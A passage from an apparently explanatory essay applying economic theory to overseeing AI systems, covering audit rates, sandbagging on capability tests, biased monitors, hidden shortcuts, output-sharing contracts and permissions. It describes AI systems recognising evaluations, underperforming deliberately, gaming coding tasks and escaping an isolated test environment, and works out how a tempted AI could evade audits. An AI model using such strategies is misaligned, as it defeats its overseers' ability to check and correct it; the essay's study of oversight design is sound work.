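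In the audit game, the principle shows that the test has no value if audit rates are the overseer's only tool. If the overseer sets one rate for systems that test as ordinary and another for systems that test as tempted, a system that plans to cheat will imitate whichever type gets the lower rate. It can do so because the two types have the same abilities. Deterring the tempted AI therefore takes a rate of at least 0.5 for both test results, and the overseer has the same options as it had without a test. It can get at most 8 by deterring the tempted AI, or at most 9(1 − q) by accepting the cheating, where q is the probability that the AI is tempted.

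### When testing for ability helps

Tests of ability can do better because the agent can only fake a lower result. Bergemann and colleagues model this deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. The following example uses their model with convenient numbers.

An AI agent makes purchases. The right amount for a job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the agent sees it. The agent prefers to spend a fixed amount more than this, called its bias. The overseer wants to minimize the average squared error and can set a spending cap. If the overseer knows the bias, the best cap is 100 minus the bias, as long as the agent can spend that much. With a bias of 10 the best cap is 90, and with a bias of 40 it is 60.

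There are two equally likely agents. The less capable one can make purchases of up to 90 and the more capable one up to 100. A test can prove that an agent can make a purchase of a given size, but not that it can't.

If the more capable agent has the smaller bias, the overseer caps it at 90 and the other agent at 60. The less capable agent would like the higher cap but can't pass the test for it, and the more capable agent has no reason to fail it. The overseer does as well as if it had known both agents' types from the start.

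If the more capable agent has the larger bias, the same approach would give a lower cap to an agent that scores high. The more capable agent would fail the test on purpose to get the higher cap of 90. The overseer's best response is to ignore the test and give both agents the same cap, about 71.

| More capable agent has the larger bias | Cap for less capable agent | Cap for more capable agent | Average squared error |
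|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer knows both types | 90 | 60 | 417 |
| Overseer relies on the test, and the more capable agent fails on purpose | 90 | 90 | 552 |
| One cap for both | 71 | 71 | 468 |

Bergemann and colleagues prove this for a continuous range of abilities. Testing gives the designer the full-information payoff if bias never rises with ability, but if bias never falls with ability, the best rule with testing does no better than one set of permissions for everyone. In intermediate cases, such as when moderately capable systems are the most biased, the best rule treats some groups of systems alike and gives looser caps to those that prove they are very capable. In every case, a lower score must not give an agent more freedom.

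This condition is a problem for existing safety policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose policies Bergemann and colleagues quote, require stronger safeguards for models that show more dangerous capabilities. If those safeguards reduce the model's freedom, a model that prefers more freedom has a reason to score low on capability evaluations. It would probably be a mistake to stop tying safeguards to scores, since a dangerous model that scores high needs them. But a low score is weak evidence that a model needs fewer safeguards.

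The result also depends on the designer knowing in advance how bias changes with ability. A test of ability can't show this, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether more capable systems will be better or worse aligned. An overseer who doesn't know whether bias rises or falls with ability would be safer using the same cap for all systems, at the risk of holding back a well-aligned one. The paper also considers only rules that cap the agent's action.

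In practice, overseers test and adjust repeatedly, which the model leaves out. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, a working paper revised in October, extends the model to agents whose types change over time and whose current behaviour affects their future permissions. Tian also proves a revelation principle for this setting. Future permissions can reward good behaviour now, but they also give an agent a reason to manage its record. In one benchmark case, the distortion from the agent's private information shrinks over time, but the distortion from actions the designer can't observe does not necessarily shrink. This gives some support to loosening control in stages, but not to assuming that a long relationship makes monitoring unnecessary. Better monitoring also gives the designer more options, although disclosing all the results may not be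 optimal.

### A weak monitor with a bias of its own

Another approach is to let a second AI system report on the first. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, a weak monitor can't do the task and doesn't know the right action, but it learns the strong system's bias exactly, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor has its own bias, so it may misreport what it learns.

Giving such a monitor more power doesn't always help, because a monitor that sets the rewards freely replaces the strong system's bias with its own. In the purchasing example, suppose the monitor's bias is 10 and the strong system's bias is either 0 or 30. If the chance that it is 30 is below about 9%, the overseer does best to let the monitor choose only between approving the system and replacing it with a fixed purchase of 50. Between 9% and 12%, the overseer should let the monitor choose which amounts to permit, and above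 12% it should let the monitor set the rewards.

The overseer can avoid this by fixing a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the monitor might report. Under the schedule for a reported bias b̂, the strong system loses 2b̂ of reward for each unit it spends. If its true bias is b, it aims for the right amount plus b − b̂, so it aims for the right amount when the report is true.

The menu also has to make the monitor report truthfully. Each schedule permits two extreme actions, far above and below the normal range, with rewards chosen so that the strong system takes one of them only when the report is false. Suppose the extremes are 60 units beyond either end of the range, and a monitor understates the bias by 10 to get its own preferred outcome. The system then takes an extreme action on a tenth of jobs, which raises the average squared error, measured from the monitor's preferred outcome,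 from 100 to about 303. Bergemann and colleagues prove that with extremes far enough out, every monitor whose bias is within a known limit reports truthfully, and the strong system chooses the right action.

This is a strong result, but it needs strong assumptions:

- The monitor knows the strong system's bias exactly, and the overseer knows a limit on the monitor's bias.
- Both systems respond optimally to their incentives and don't collude.
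- The overseer can attach precise rewards to every action and is willing to permit the extreme ones.

The menu is also fragile. If an honest monitor mistakenly understates the bias by 5, the strong system goes to an extreme on one job in 20. The overseer's average squared error is then about 219, compared with 24 if the schedules didn't include the extremes. An overseer would want to know how accurate its monitor is before using such a menu.

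### What developers report about their models

All these models assume that a follower behaves differently when it expects its behaviour to affect the rule. An AI system can do this only if it can at least sometimes tell a test from ordinary work.

Developers' recent reports suggest that many systems can distinguish evaluations from deployment. According to Bergemann and colleagues' summary, OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 often reasons explicitly about the purpose of evaluations. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 5 can tell evaluations from deployment when asked, although it rarely states that it believes it is being evaluated in more realistic tests. Anthropic also reported that a training snapshot related to Claude Mythos 5 became more aware of its grader during training.

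There is less evidence about deliberate underperformance. Bergemann and colleagues cite work from 2024, including OpenAI's report on its o1 model, in which models scored lower after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of knowledge. These experiments show that models can respond to such an incentive when someone points it out, but not how often they underperform when nobody has mentioned the consequences.

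An AI can mislead its overseer even if it recognizes only some tests. Suppose a tempted AI recognizes 90% of test jobs and complies on those, but takes the shortcut whenever it believes the work is real. In a test with an audit rate of 30%, the overseer finds shortcuts on 10% of jobs. If the overseer treats these as mistakes, it fits a λ of about 11, sets an audit rate of 35% and expects a payoff of 8.5. On real jobs the AI takes the shortcut every time, and the overseer gets 0. A low failure rate in a test may therefore mean either that the AI rarely misbehaves or that it usually recognizes tests.

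Neither kind of evidence settles whether a system intends to deceive. Bergemann and colleagues describe two ways the same behaviour could arise. A system might understand that its results affect how people treat it later and act accordingly. Alternatively, training might correct only the misbehaviour that developers detect, which would favour systems that misbehave only when oversight is weak, without any of them understanding why. They cite a 2026 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that AI agents often gamed coding tasks without writing down any plan to deceive. That fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, because a system's written reasoning may be incomplete.

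The two explanations have the same consequence for setting an audit rate, since under both, behaviour in the test is a poor guide to behaviour on real jobs. They differ in which remedies are likely to work. A system that anticipates consequences can respond to a policy that makes honesty the better option as soon as it learns of the policy. A habit left over from training probably won't change until the developer trains the system under the new policy.

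## Planning for actions the overseer never listed

The AI has so far always chosen from the actions in the overseer's table, even when it made mistakes or imitated another type. Now suppose that it finds another action, a hidden shortcut that also skips the real work but leaves so few traces that an audit detects it only one time in five. The hidden shortcut is worth 0.8 to the AI if no audit detects it and −3 if one does. At audit rate p, its average value is

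(1 − 0.2p) × 0.8 + 0.2p × (−3) = 0.8 − 0.76p.

Even at p = 1 this is 0.04, which is more than the 0 from complying. Each audit still lowers the overseer's payoff by 4, and the overseer recovers the 4 only when it detects something, so it loses 3.2 on average each time it audits a hidden shortcut.

| Audit rate | AI's value for the ordinary shortcut | AI's value for the hidden shortcut | Payoff the overseer expects | Payoff it gets |
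|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.61 | 9 | −0.8 |
| 0.50 | −1 | 0.42 | 8 | −1.6 |
| 1.00 | −3 | 0.04 | 6 | −3.2 |

More auditing costs more and deters nothing.

A margin can cover a limited error in a listed payoff, but not a hidden shortcut that is missing from the table. Auditing every job gives the widest possible margin against the ordinary shortcut, but the AI still gains more from the hidden one than from complying. A prior over AI types doesn't help either if the types differ only in how they value the listed actions. Past records don't help predict an action that the AI hasn't found yet, and a more capable successor may find it immediately.

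Once the overseer learns of the hidden shortcut, it can plan for the shortcut as it would for any listed action. For example, raising the penalty from 3 to 12 would deter the shortcut at an audit rate of about 0.31. But audits might detect the next unlisted action only one time in fifty, and then even a penalty of 12 would not deter that action at any audit rate.

### Knowing that the list is incomplete

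Game theorists who study unawareness distinguish it from giving an action a probability of zero. A player who gives an action zero probability can still describe it and work out what would follow from it, but a player who is unaware of the action can't include it in the model at all. In models of games with unawareness, each player reasons with its own list of actions, and one player may know that the other's list is shorter. An overseer that announces a penalty for a particular trick may make the AI aware of the trick.

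An overseer can know that its list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. It can then set aside some probability for "something else". Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that when a new possibility comes to light, the old ones should keep their relative probabilities. Suppose an overseer believed the AI was ordinary with probability 95% and tempted with probability 5%. If it now thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI uses the hidden shortcut, the other two probabilities shrink to 76% and 4%. The overseer most needs the 20% figure, but the rule doesn't determine it.

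### Paying a share of the output

Another approach is to tie the AI's payoff to the overseer's own. *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information* (Hurwicz and Shapiro, 1978) studies an early version, in which a landlord sees a sharecropper's harvest but not the effort behind it. If the effort of producing y lowers the sharecropper's payoff by ky², a sharecropper who keeps a share a of the harvest produces a/(2k), and the landlord gets a(1 − a)/(2k). This is largest at a = 1/2 whatever k is, so the landlord can choose the best share without knowing k.

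If the landlord can use schedules other than fixed shares, no schedule is best against every worker. Hurwicz and Shapiro therefore compare schedules by the worst-case ratio, across workers, of the landlord's gain to what a fully informed landlord could get. An even split is again the best choice. With quadratic costs, it always secures half of the informed landlord's gain, 1/(8k) out of 1/(4k). If the landlord can put an upper or lower limit on k, a better schedule than the even split is available.

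This landlord knows the worker's options, which are to grow more or less, and is unsure only of the cost. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) considers a principal who knows only some of the agent's available actions and has no prior over the rest. An action is a probability distribution over output together with a cost to the agent. The principal can pay only according to output, can't pay less than zero, and judges each contract by its worst result over every set of actions that includes the known ones.

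To apply this to the audit game, suppose the overseer can eventually see what each job was worth, perhaps from how well the delivered code runs in use. It stops auditing and pays the AI a share a of that value. Suppose also that no action, listed or not, is worth more than 1.6 to the AI before payment. Complying is worth 0 before payment, so compared with the most tempting action that could exist, it costs the AI c = 1.6. The guarantee follows in three steps:

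1. The AI can comply, which produces y and leaves it with ay − c after the cost.
2. If it does anything else, that must be worth at least as much to it. Costs are never negative on this scale, so its payment must be at least ay − c.
3. For every unit the AI receives, the overseer keeps (1 − a)/a. The overseer therefore gets at least

(1 − a)/a × (ay − c) = (1 − a)(y − c/a).

This expands to y + c − ay − c/a, which is largest when ay = c/a, or a = √(c/y). With y = 10 and c = 1.6, the best share is 0.4 and the guarantee is 0.6 × (10 − 4) = 3.6.

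The AI no longer prefers the hidden shortcut, which produces nothing and so is worth only 0.8 to it, compared with 4 for complying. The worst unlisted action for the overseer produces 6 and is worth 1.6 to the AI before payment. The AI is then paid 2.4, which brings its total to 4, the same as for complying, and the overseer keeps the remaining 3.6.

| Share paid to the AI | Overseer's payoff if the AI complies | Lowest output the AI would choose | Guarantee |
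|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 7.7 | 2.3 |

If the overseer were sure its list was complete, it would give the AI a tenth of the output, just enough to outweigh the ordinary shortcut, and keep 9. Protecting against unlisted actions lowers the overseer's portion to 6 when the AI complies. Giving the AI a share of the output also lets the overseer benefit from unlisted actions that are better than complying. If the AI finds a method that produces 15 with no extra effort, it will use it and the overseer will get 9.

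### Why a proportional payment works best

Carroll's main theorem is that no other contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one. To see what can go wrong with other contracts, suppose the overseer sets a pass mark, paying 4 for any job worth at least 5. Complying still earns the AI 4. But an unlisted action that is itself worth 1.6 to the AI might produce exactly 5 on 60% of jobs and nothing on the rest. The AI would again total 0.6 × 4 + 1.6 = 4, and the overseer would average 0.6 × (5 − 4) = 0.6.

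If the agent takes an unlisted action, the principal knows only that he likes it at least as much as the known ones. To guarantee herself a profit from this, she needs a straight-line relation between his payment and her profit. For any contract that guarantees something, Carroll finds a straight line that lies on or above the contract's payments and preserves the relation behind its guarantee. Paying according to the line makes the agent at least as well off from the known actions, so the guarantee is at least as high. The principal can then drop any fixed payment in the line, since it doesn't affect what the agent chooses.

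Profit sharing also protected Madarász and Prat's seller against small errors about buyers' tastes, whereas Carroll's guarantee holds however different the new action is from the known ones. The result is the same if the principal allows for just one extra action, as long as it could be any action. The theorem would no longer hold if she allowed only for actions close to those she knows.

Ties matter much less here than they did for the optimal audit rate, because any positive share gives the same guarantee whether the AI breaks ties for or against the overseer. Mistakes by the AI also do limited damage. If the AI accepts any action up to 0.2 worse than its best, the guarantee at a share of 0.4 falls from 3.6 to 3.3.

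### What the guarantee requires of an AI system

The hardest premise to meet is that **the overseer measures output correctly**. Suppose the overseer can't see what a job was worth and scores each one with the old audit, which mistakes four in five hidden shortcuts for good work worth 10. A hidden shortcut then scores 8 on average, which earns the AI 3.2. Adding the shortcut's private value of 0.8 brings the AI's total to 4, the same as it gets from complying. If the AI chooses the shortcut, the overseer pays it 3.2 on average and gets nothing in return, in addition to paying for the audits.

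An unlisted action that corrupts the score completely is worse. If it makes a worthless job look like one worth 10, the AI receives 4 plus any private benefit from the action. The overseer gets −4, and giving the AI a larger share increases the loss. If the overseer can limit the corruption so that no action inflates the score by more than 2, it is still guaranteed 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. The overseer therefore needs to know how far unlisted actions can distort its measurements.

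The guarantee assumes that the AI values the payment. If a unit of payment is worth only half a unit to the AI, the guarantee at a share of 0.4 falls to 1.2, and it disappears if a unit is worth less than 0.4 to the AI. Bergemann and colleagues note that an AI system's preferences emerge from several stages of training and are often opaque. A deployed system may receive no reward for its work, and the guarantee would then depend on whether training had left it with a lasting preference for the same thing. The private value of other actions also has to be limited. If an unlisted action could be worth more than 10 to the AI, no share would guarantee anything, and Carroll says that the model doesn't suit cases where the agent might steal all the output.

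**At least one good action is available.** The overseer has to know that the AI can comply and roughly how much it loses by complying. This is probably the easiest premise to check, because an AI can't fake an ability in a test. The premise may still fail on unusually hard jobs. If the best known action produces 5 instead of 10, the guarantee drops from 3.6 to about 0.9.

Carroll assumes that harm has a limit, setting the lowest possible output at 0. If output could instead fall to −50, the best contract would have to start paying from that point, so that the AI lost some payment for every unit of damage. It would pay about 16% of the amount by which output exceeded −50. A compliant AI would then receive 9.8 of the 10 it produced, and the guarantee would be about −8, so the overseer would be safer not using the AI. With these numbers, the guarantee turns negative once the worst possible damage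 exceeds about 11.

The overseer would be making a mistake if it tried to save money by paying the AI 40% of positive output and ignoring damage. If the AI took an unlisted gamble that produced 20 half the time and −50 the other half, it would earn an average of 4, the same as for complying, while the overseer would lose an average of 19.

Some of these difficulties are smaller in training, where the payment is a reward signal and the overseer gives up almost nothing by issuing it. The overseer then keeps the whole output, and the guarantee becomes y − c/a, which is 6 at a share of 0.4 and 8.4 at a share of 1. The signal can also be negative, so it can fall in proportion to any damage. But a corrupted score could show 100 instead of 10, and the AI gains more from that when the reward is stronger. Stronger rewards therefore help only if the score is hard to corrupt.

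### Drawing the share at random

Kambhampati (2022) showed in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that if the best single contract pays the agent a positive share, the principal can improve on Carroll's guarantee by drawing the share at random. The agent sees the share before acting.

The worst unlisted action against a share of 0.4 produces 6 and is privately worth 1.6 to the AI. Suppose the overseer chooses between shares of 0.3 and 0.5 with equal probability. At 0.5, the AI gets 5 from complying and only 4.6 from the unlisted action, so it complies and the overseer gets 5. At 0.3, the AI prefers the unlisted action, and the overseer gets 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. The overseer therefore averages 4.6, compared with 3.6 at a fixed share of 0.4. Other unlisted actions would lower this average further, but no single set of actions is the worst for every share.

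Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, found the best distribution of shares. The guarantee with one known action is the largest value of

(ay − c) / (−ln(1 − a))

over all shares a. For y = 10 and c = 1.6 it is about 4.9. The overseer draws shares between 0 and about 0.51, with an average of about 0.29. Every contract it might offer is still linear. The relative gain from randomizing has no upper limit and grows as the cost of the known action approaches its output. The overseer doesn't even have to bind itself to the draw, because against the worst set of actions every share in the range earns it the same.

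The improvement depends on the set of unlisted actions being fixed before the share is drawn. Kambhampati and colleagues note that if the worst set could depend on the share, the guarantee would fall back to Carroll's. A landlord can reasonably assume that drawing lots doesn't change what his tenant is able to do. That assumption is less clearly right for an AI system that the overseer trains after drawing the share, since training under different rewards may produce different abilities.

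Letting the AI choose its share from a menu doesn't improve the guarantee, with or without randomization. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite several related models in which the best single contract isn't linear.

### Restricting what the system can do

An overseer can also forbid actions instead of adjusting their rewards. Tian distinguishes what an AI agent can do (its capability) from what the designer permits it to do (its authorization). Bergemann and colleagues treat a permission as an extreme reward schedule that allows or forbids each action, though their analysis assumes that all possible actions are known.

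The overseer can block actions they never thought of by listing what the AI is permitted to do and blocking everything else by default. This protection doesn't depend on what the AI values or on a correct measure of its output. A list of forbidden actions doesn't provide it, because that list has the same gaps as the payoff table.

Overseers usually grant permissions for tools, and an unlisted action may be a new use of a permitted tool. If the AI needs only a code editor both to comply and to take the hidden shortcut, no tool permission can block the shortcut without also blocking compliance. In that case, restrictions are mainly useful for limiting the damage. When a job could do 50 in damage, the best share contract had a guarantee of about −8. Cutting the AI off from live systems so that the damage can't exceed 5 raises the guarantee to about 1.8. The software that enforces the restriction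 can also have gaps, as it did when agents left their isolated environment in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation.

Restricting the AI makes it less useful. If cutting it off from live systems lowered the value of compliant work from 10 to 8, the guarantee would be about 0.5 instead of 1.8, and it would reach zero if the value fell to about 7.3. The overseer would also lose any better methods the AI might have found with wider access.

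Suppose a stricter set of permissions rules out the hidden shortcut but lowers the value of compliant work from 10 to 7. With an audit rate of 0.25, the overseer gets 6. Without the restriction, it gets 9 if the AI has no hidden shortcut and −0.8 if it has one. The restriction is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a hidden shortcut is above about 31%. If the unlisted action instead did damage of −50, the restriction would be worthwhile above about 5%. The overseer can measure the lost usefulness by running the same jobs with and without the restriction. It can only guess at the chance of an unlisted action, so it is probably better to ask how large that chance would have to be to justify the restriction than to seek an exact estimate.

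*Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a similar trade-off for a principal who chooses which actions to permit. A set that is too restrictive rules out actions that would have helped her, and one that is too permissive lets a biased agent act against her interest. For example, the purchasing agent from the previous section likes to spend 10 more than the right amount. With a cap of 80, it spends 20 too little when the right amount is 100. With no cap, it always spends 10 too much. A cap of 90 keeps the error to at most 10 in either direction, whatever the right amount is. The paper judges permissions by minimax regret and lets the principal choose at random among sets of permitted actions.

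*Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) also uses no prior over the right action, but it assumes that the principal knows the agent's preferences. Both papers place the possible actions on a known scale, so the principal knows which actions exist but not which one is right.

### Letting the AI propose new actions

An overseer could recover some of the lost usefulness by inviting the AI to propose actions that aren't on the permitted list. The overseer adds each proposed action to its table before the AI can use it. But the AI may keep quiet about actions that would benefit only the overseer.

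*Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) analyses this problem. An agent knows which options are feasible and can hide some of them but can't invent any. Once the agent discloses an option, the principal knows exactly what it is worth to both sides. She commits in advance to how she will choose from whatever the agent discloses.

Suppose the overseer already knows a method worth 6 to it and 3 to the AI. The AI may know a better method, worth 10 to the overseer but only 1 to the AI. If the overseer always adopts the method it likes best, the AI will never disclose the better one. To get honest disclosure, the overseer has to make the AI at least as well off when it discloses the method as when it doesn't. Its best rule depends on how likely the AI is to know the better method:

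- If the chance is below one half, the overseer does best to keep using the old method, even if the AI discloses the better one. It gets 6.
- If the chance is above one half, the overseer adopts the better method whenever the AI discloses it. When the AI discloses nothing, the overseer uses the old method on only a third of jobs and leaves the others undone, which lowers the AI's payoff to 1. At a chance of 80%, the overseer averages 8.4.

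In the second case, an AI with nothing to disclose loses most of its work, and the overseer has to stick to this even when it suspects the AI is being honest.

Gan and Li find the same pattern when agents differ in capability and more capable agents have all the options of less capable ones. Over some ranges of capability, the principal can make full use of everything the agent discloses, because the agent also gains from disclosing more. Over other ranges, she has to hold the agent's payoff constant and forgo some of the benefit from the new options. She needs a prior to choose where to hold it constant, but rules of this form are the only ones that no other rule beats under every prior. She also does better with more fallback options of her own, so an overseer gains from keeping other ways to get the work done.

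The analysis assumes the agent can't use an option it has hidden. This holds for a tool the overseer has to unlock, but not for the hidden shortcut, which the AI can take without asking. The overseer could offer a reward for reporting the shortcut, but at an audit rate of 0.25, the shortcut is worth 0.61 per job to the AI. If the AI expects to do another thousand jobs, the reward would have to be worth more than 610 to it.

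## Checking what the follower can observe of the rule

An overseer that has listed every action correctly can still fail to deter a shortcut, because the AI responds to the audit rate it believes in rather than the true one. The AI may see an occasionally wrong report of the rule. It may have to spend effort to find out the rule, or infer it from a limited number of past audits. Or it may see the rule perfectly but doubt that the overseer will keep to it.

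### Bagwell's argument

The economist Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) that even a tiny chance of misreading the leader's choice destroys the advantage of moving first. Turocy works through Bagwell's example game numerically in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (2016). Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
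|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Playing C always gives the leader one unit more than S, so when the players move simultaneously, both choose C and the leader gets 4. If the leader commits to S and the follower sees it, the follower prefers to play S too, so the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees a signal of the leader's action that is right 99% of the time, and consider only equilibria in which neither player randomizes:

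1. If the follower is certain that the leader chose S, it treats a signal of C as one of the 1% of errors and plays S whatever the signal.
2. The leader can then switch to C and get 6 instead of 5, so the follower's certainty was misplaced.
3. If the follower is certain that the leader chose C, it plays C whatever the signal, and the leader's best choice is indeed C.

The only such equilibrium is the one from simultaneous play, and the leader gets 4. A signal that was wrong one time in a million would give the same result.

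The audit game has the same problem. Suppose the overseer installs either a program that audits 30% of jobs or no program, and the AI sees a signal of that choice that is correct 99% of the time. An AI that is certain that the program is installed complies even when the signal indicates no audits. The overseer could therefore skip the program and save 1.2 per job. In the only equilibrium without randomization, the overseer never audits, the AI takes a shortcut on every job, and the overseer's payoff is 0.

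### Which premises the replies reject

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reject the restriction to players who don't randomize and show that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. With a 1% error rate, the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower is then indifferent between S and C after a signal of C, because the signal is equally likely to be a misreading of S or a correct report of C. The follower plays S after every signal of S and after about 49% of signals of C, which makes the leader indifferent too. The leader gets about 4.99. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

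The game has another mixed equilibrium, in which the leader almost always plays C and gets about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the equilibrium that is better for the leader. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) prove in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, in games with more players and generic payoffs, small noise always leaves at least one outcome of the noiseless game nearly unchanged.

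In the audit game, the corresponding equilibrium earns the overseer 8.79, almost as much as the 8.8 from a perfectly visible program. The overseer installs the program 99.8% of the time. The AI always complies when the reading shows audits, and complies 88% of the time when it shows none. This equilibrium is a weak basis for an oversight plan because the AI is indifferent when the reading shows no audits, so it has no reason to comply at that particular rate. The 88% is just the rate that makes the overseer indifferent between installing the program and not installing it.

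Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students in Berlin play a game like Bagwell's for money, with a new partner each round. In the noisy versions, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew a numbered chip. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower decided before opening the envelope.

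| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders choosing S in the first round | Leaders choosing S in the last round | Share choosing S over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 5 rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 1%, 5 rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 10%, 5 rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 10%, 10 rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

Bagwell's argument predicts that leaders will learn to choose C and followers will learn to ignore the signal. Inexperienced leaders facing 10% noise mostly chose C, but they moved away from it with practice. Followers who saw the signal S responded with C in only 16 of 212 cases.

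The followers were also right to trust the signal. In this game, a follower does better by ignoring a signal of C only if leaders choose S more often than the signal is accurate, and on average they didn't. Unlike these followers, Bagwell's follower is already certain what the leader did, so it ignores the signal.

In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) reply mainly by rejecting the premise that the follower has no doubt about the leader's behaviour. Any doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality makes the signal worth reading, and a leader can influence a follower who reads it. In their example, the leader doesn't know whether the follower will see its choice, and committing is an equilibrium if the follower has at least a three-quarters chance of seeing it.

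The audit game needs much less, because occasional reliable looks by the AI can do as much as constant visibility. Suppose the AI sees the installed program on a share v of jobs, and the overseer can't tell which. An overseer who skipped the program would get 10 on the jobs where the AI didn't look and 0 on the others, or 10(1 − v) on average. Installing the program yields 8.8, so the overseer has no reason to skip it if v is at least 12%.

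### When looking has a cost

The AI might check the overseer's rule less often if checking takes effort. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies rivals who spend effort to win a prize, such as two pressure groups lobbying over a law. The second group can pay a small fee to see how much the first has spent. In equilibrium, it already predicts that amount correctly, so it never pays the fee. The first group's spending then can't influence the second, and the first group loses the advantage of moving first, however small the fee.

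The mixed equilibrium that answered Bagwell isn't available here. The leader could give the follower a reason to watch by randomizing its effort, but one level of effort is always more profitable for the leader than any other, so it chooses that level. The result changes if the follower pays to see the effect of the effort instead of the effort itself. Luck also influences the effect, so the follower can learn something by watching even if it predicts the effort perfectly. If the fee is small enough, the leader then keeps its full advantage.

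In the audit game, the result depends on how finely the overseer can adjust its rate. Suppose the AI can check the true rate at a cost of 0.01:

- If the overseer can set any rate, it will choose 0.25 to deter an AI that checks, or 0 if it expects the AI not to check. Neither rate makes a shortcut worse for the AI than complying, so the AI takes the shortcut without checking and the overseer gets 0.
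- If the overseer can only install the 30% program or nothing, there is an equilibrium in which it installs the program 99% of the time, the AI checks on 12% of jobs, and the overseer gets 8.8.

An overseer can thus gain from being unable to fine-tune its own rule.

Later work drops other assumptions behind the result on costly observation. In Pelosse (2024), *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, the follower can buy a more or less precise signal instead of choosing between seeing everything and seeing nothing. The leader can also have a trustworthy third party make the random draw, which stops the leader from switching back to its favourite action. Some equilibria then preserve the full value of commitment.

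In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), Morgan and Várdy replace exact rationality with quantal response and find that this restores the value of commitment. A quantal follower sometimes pays to observe the leader's move even when it isn't worth the fee, and it can never predict a quantal leader with certainty. The occasional mistakes that made the standard audit rate fragile therefore help protect the advantage of moving first.

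### Inferring a random rule from a sample

If the rule is randomized, the follower may see only individual draws from it. In Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, the follower watches N decisions, treats the observed frequencies as the leader's true probabilities and responds optimally to them. The follower believes the leader is committed and is uncertain only about the probabilities.

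Suppose the AI has seen 20 audit decisions and complies if at least five were audits, which matches its threshold rate of 0.25. At a true rate of 0.25, this happens with probability 0.585, so the overseer's expected payoff is 0.585 × 9, or about 5.3. At a rate of 0.45, the AI sees five or more audits 98% of the time, and the expected payoff is about 8.0. At 0.5, the AI misjudges the rate even less often, but this gain is smaller than the burden of the extra audits, so the payoff is slightly lower.

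| Decisions the AI has seen | Payoff at a rate of 0.25 | Best rate | Payoff at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3 | 0.44 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.36 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.29 | 8.8 |

At an audit rate of 0.25, more observations make the overseer worse off. In a small sample, the AI often sees exactly five audits in 20 and, by assumption, breaks the tie by complying. If it took the shortcut in those cases, the overseer would get 3.4 with 20 observations, and the best rate would rise to about 0.5. In larger samples, ties become rare and the payoff settles at 4.5, because the AI's estimate is too low about half the time.

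Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this failure is general when the leader has two actions. If the standard commitment is mixed and the leader's payoff drops at the border where the follower switches, the leader's expected loss is at least half the drop in the limit of large N. This is because the follower's estimate is about equally likely to fall on either side of the border, and a larger sample only brings it closer to the border. In their simplest example, the leader expects 0.5 from the standard commitment but gets 0 on average for any odd number of observations.

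Their repair moves the commitment away from the border, into the region where the wanted response is strictly best. The leader moves just far enough that the follower's estimate will probably stay inside the region. Random error in a frequency shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the required distance shrinks almost as fast, and the leader's payoff approaches the standard value. In the table, the audit rate falls from 0.44 towards 0.25 as the AI sees more decisions.

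With only two leader actions, the commitment can move in just one direction. With more, the region may come to a sharp point at the standard commitment, so moving away from one border brings the rule close to another, and the repair works less well for a given N. The repair also needs a sample that is large compared with the number of leader actions, and it can't work if no rule makes the wanted response strictly best, as in the audit game without a penalty.

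Muthukumar and Sahai also simulated random security games with five targets. The standard commitment did badly on average, while the repaired commitment's shortfall shrank roughly with √N. Once the leader has computed the standard commitment, repairing it takes almost no extra computation, whereas finding the exact optimum for a given N is NP-hard.

Both this method and COBRA's anchoring allow for a follower that misperceives the rule, but anchoring shifts the perceived rate by a fixed amount, while sampling makes it vary at random. An overseer can offset a known shift exactly, but when the error is random it has to accept either some failures or the loss from a wider margin.

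### Whether the leader gains by hiding the rule

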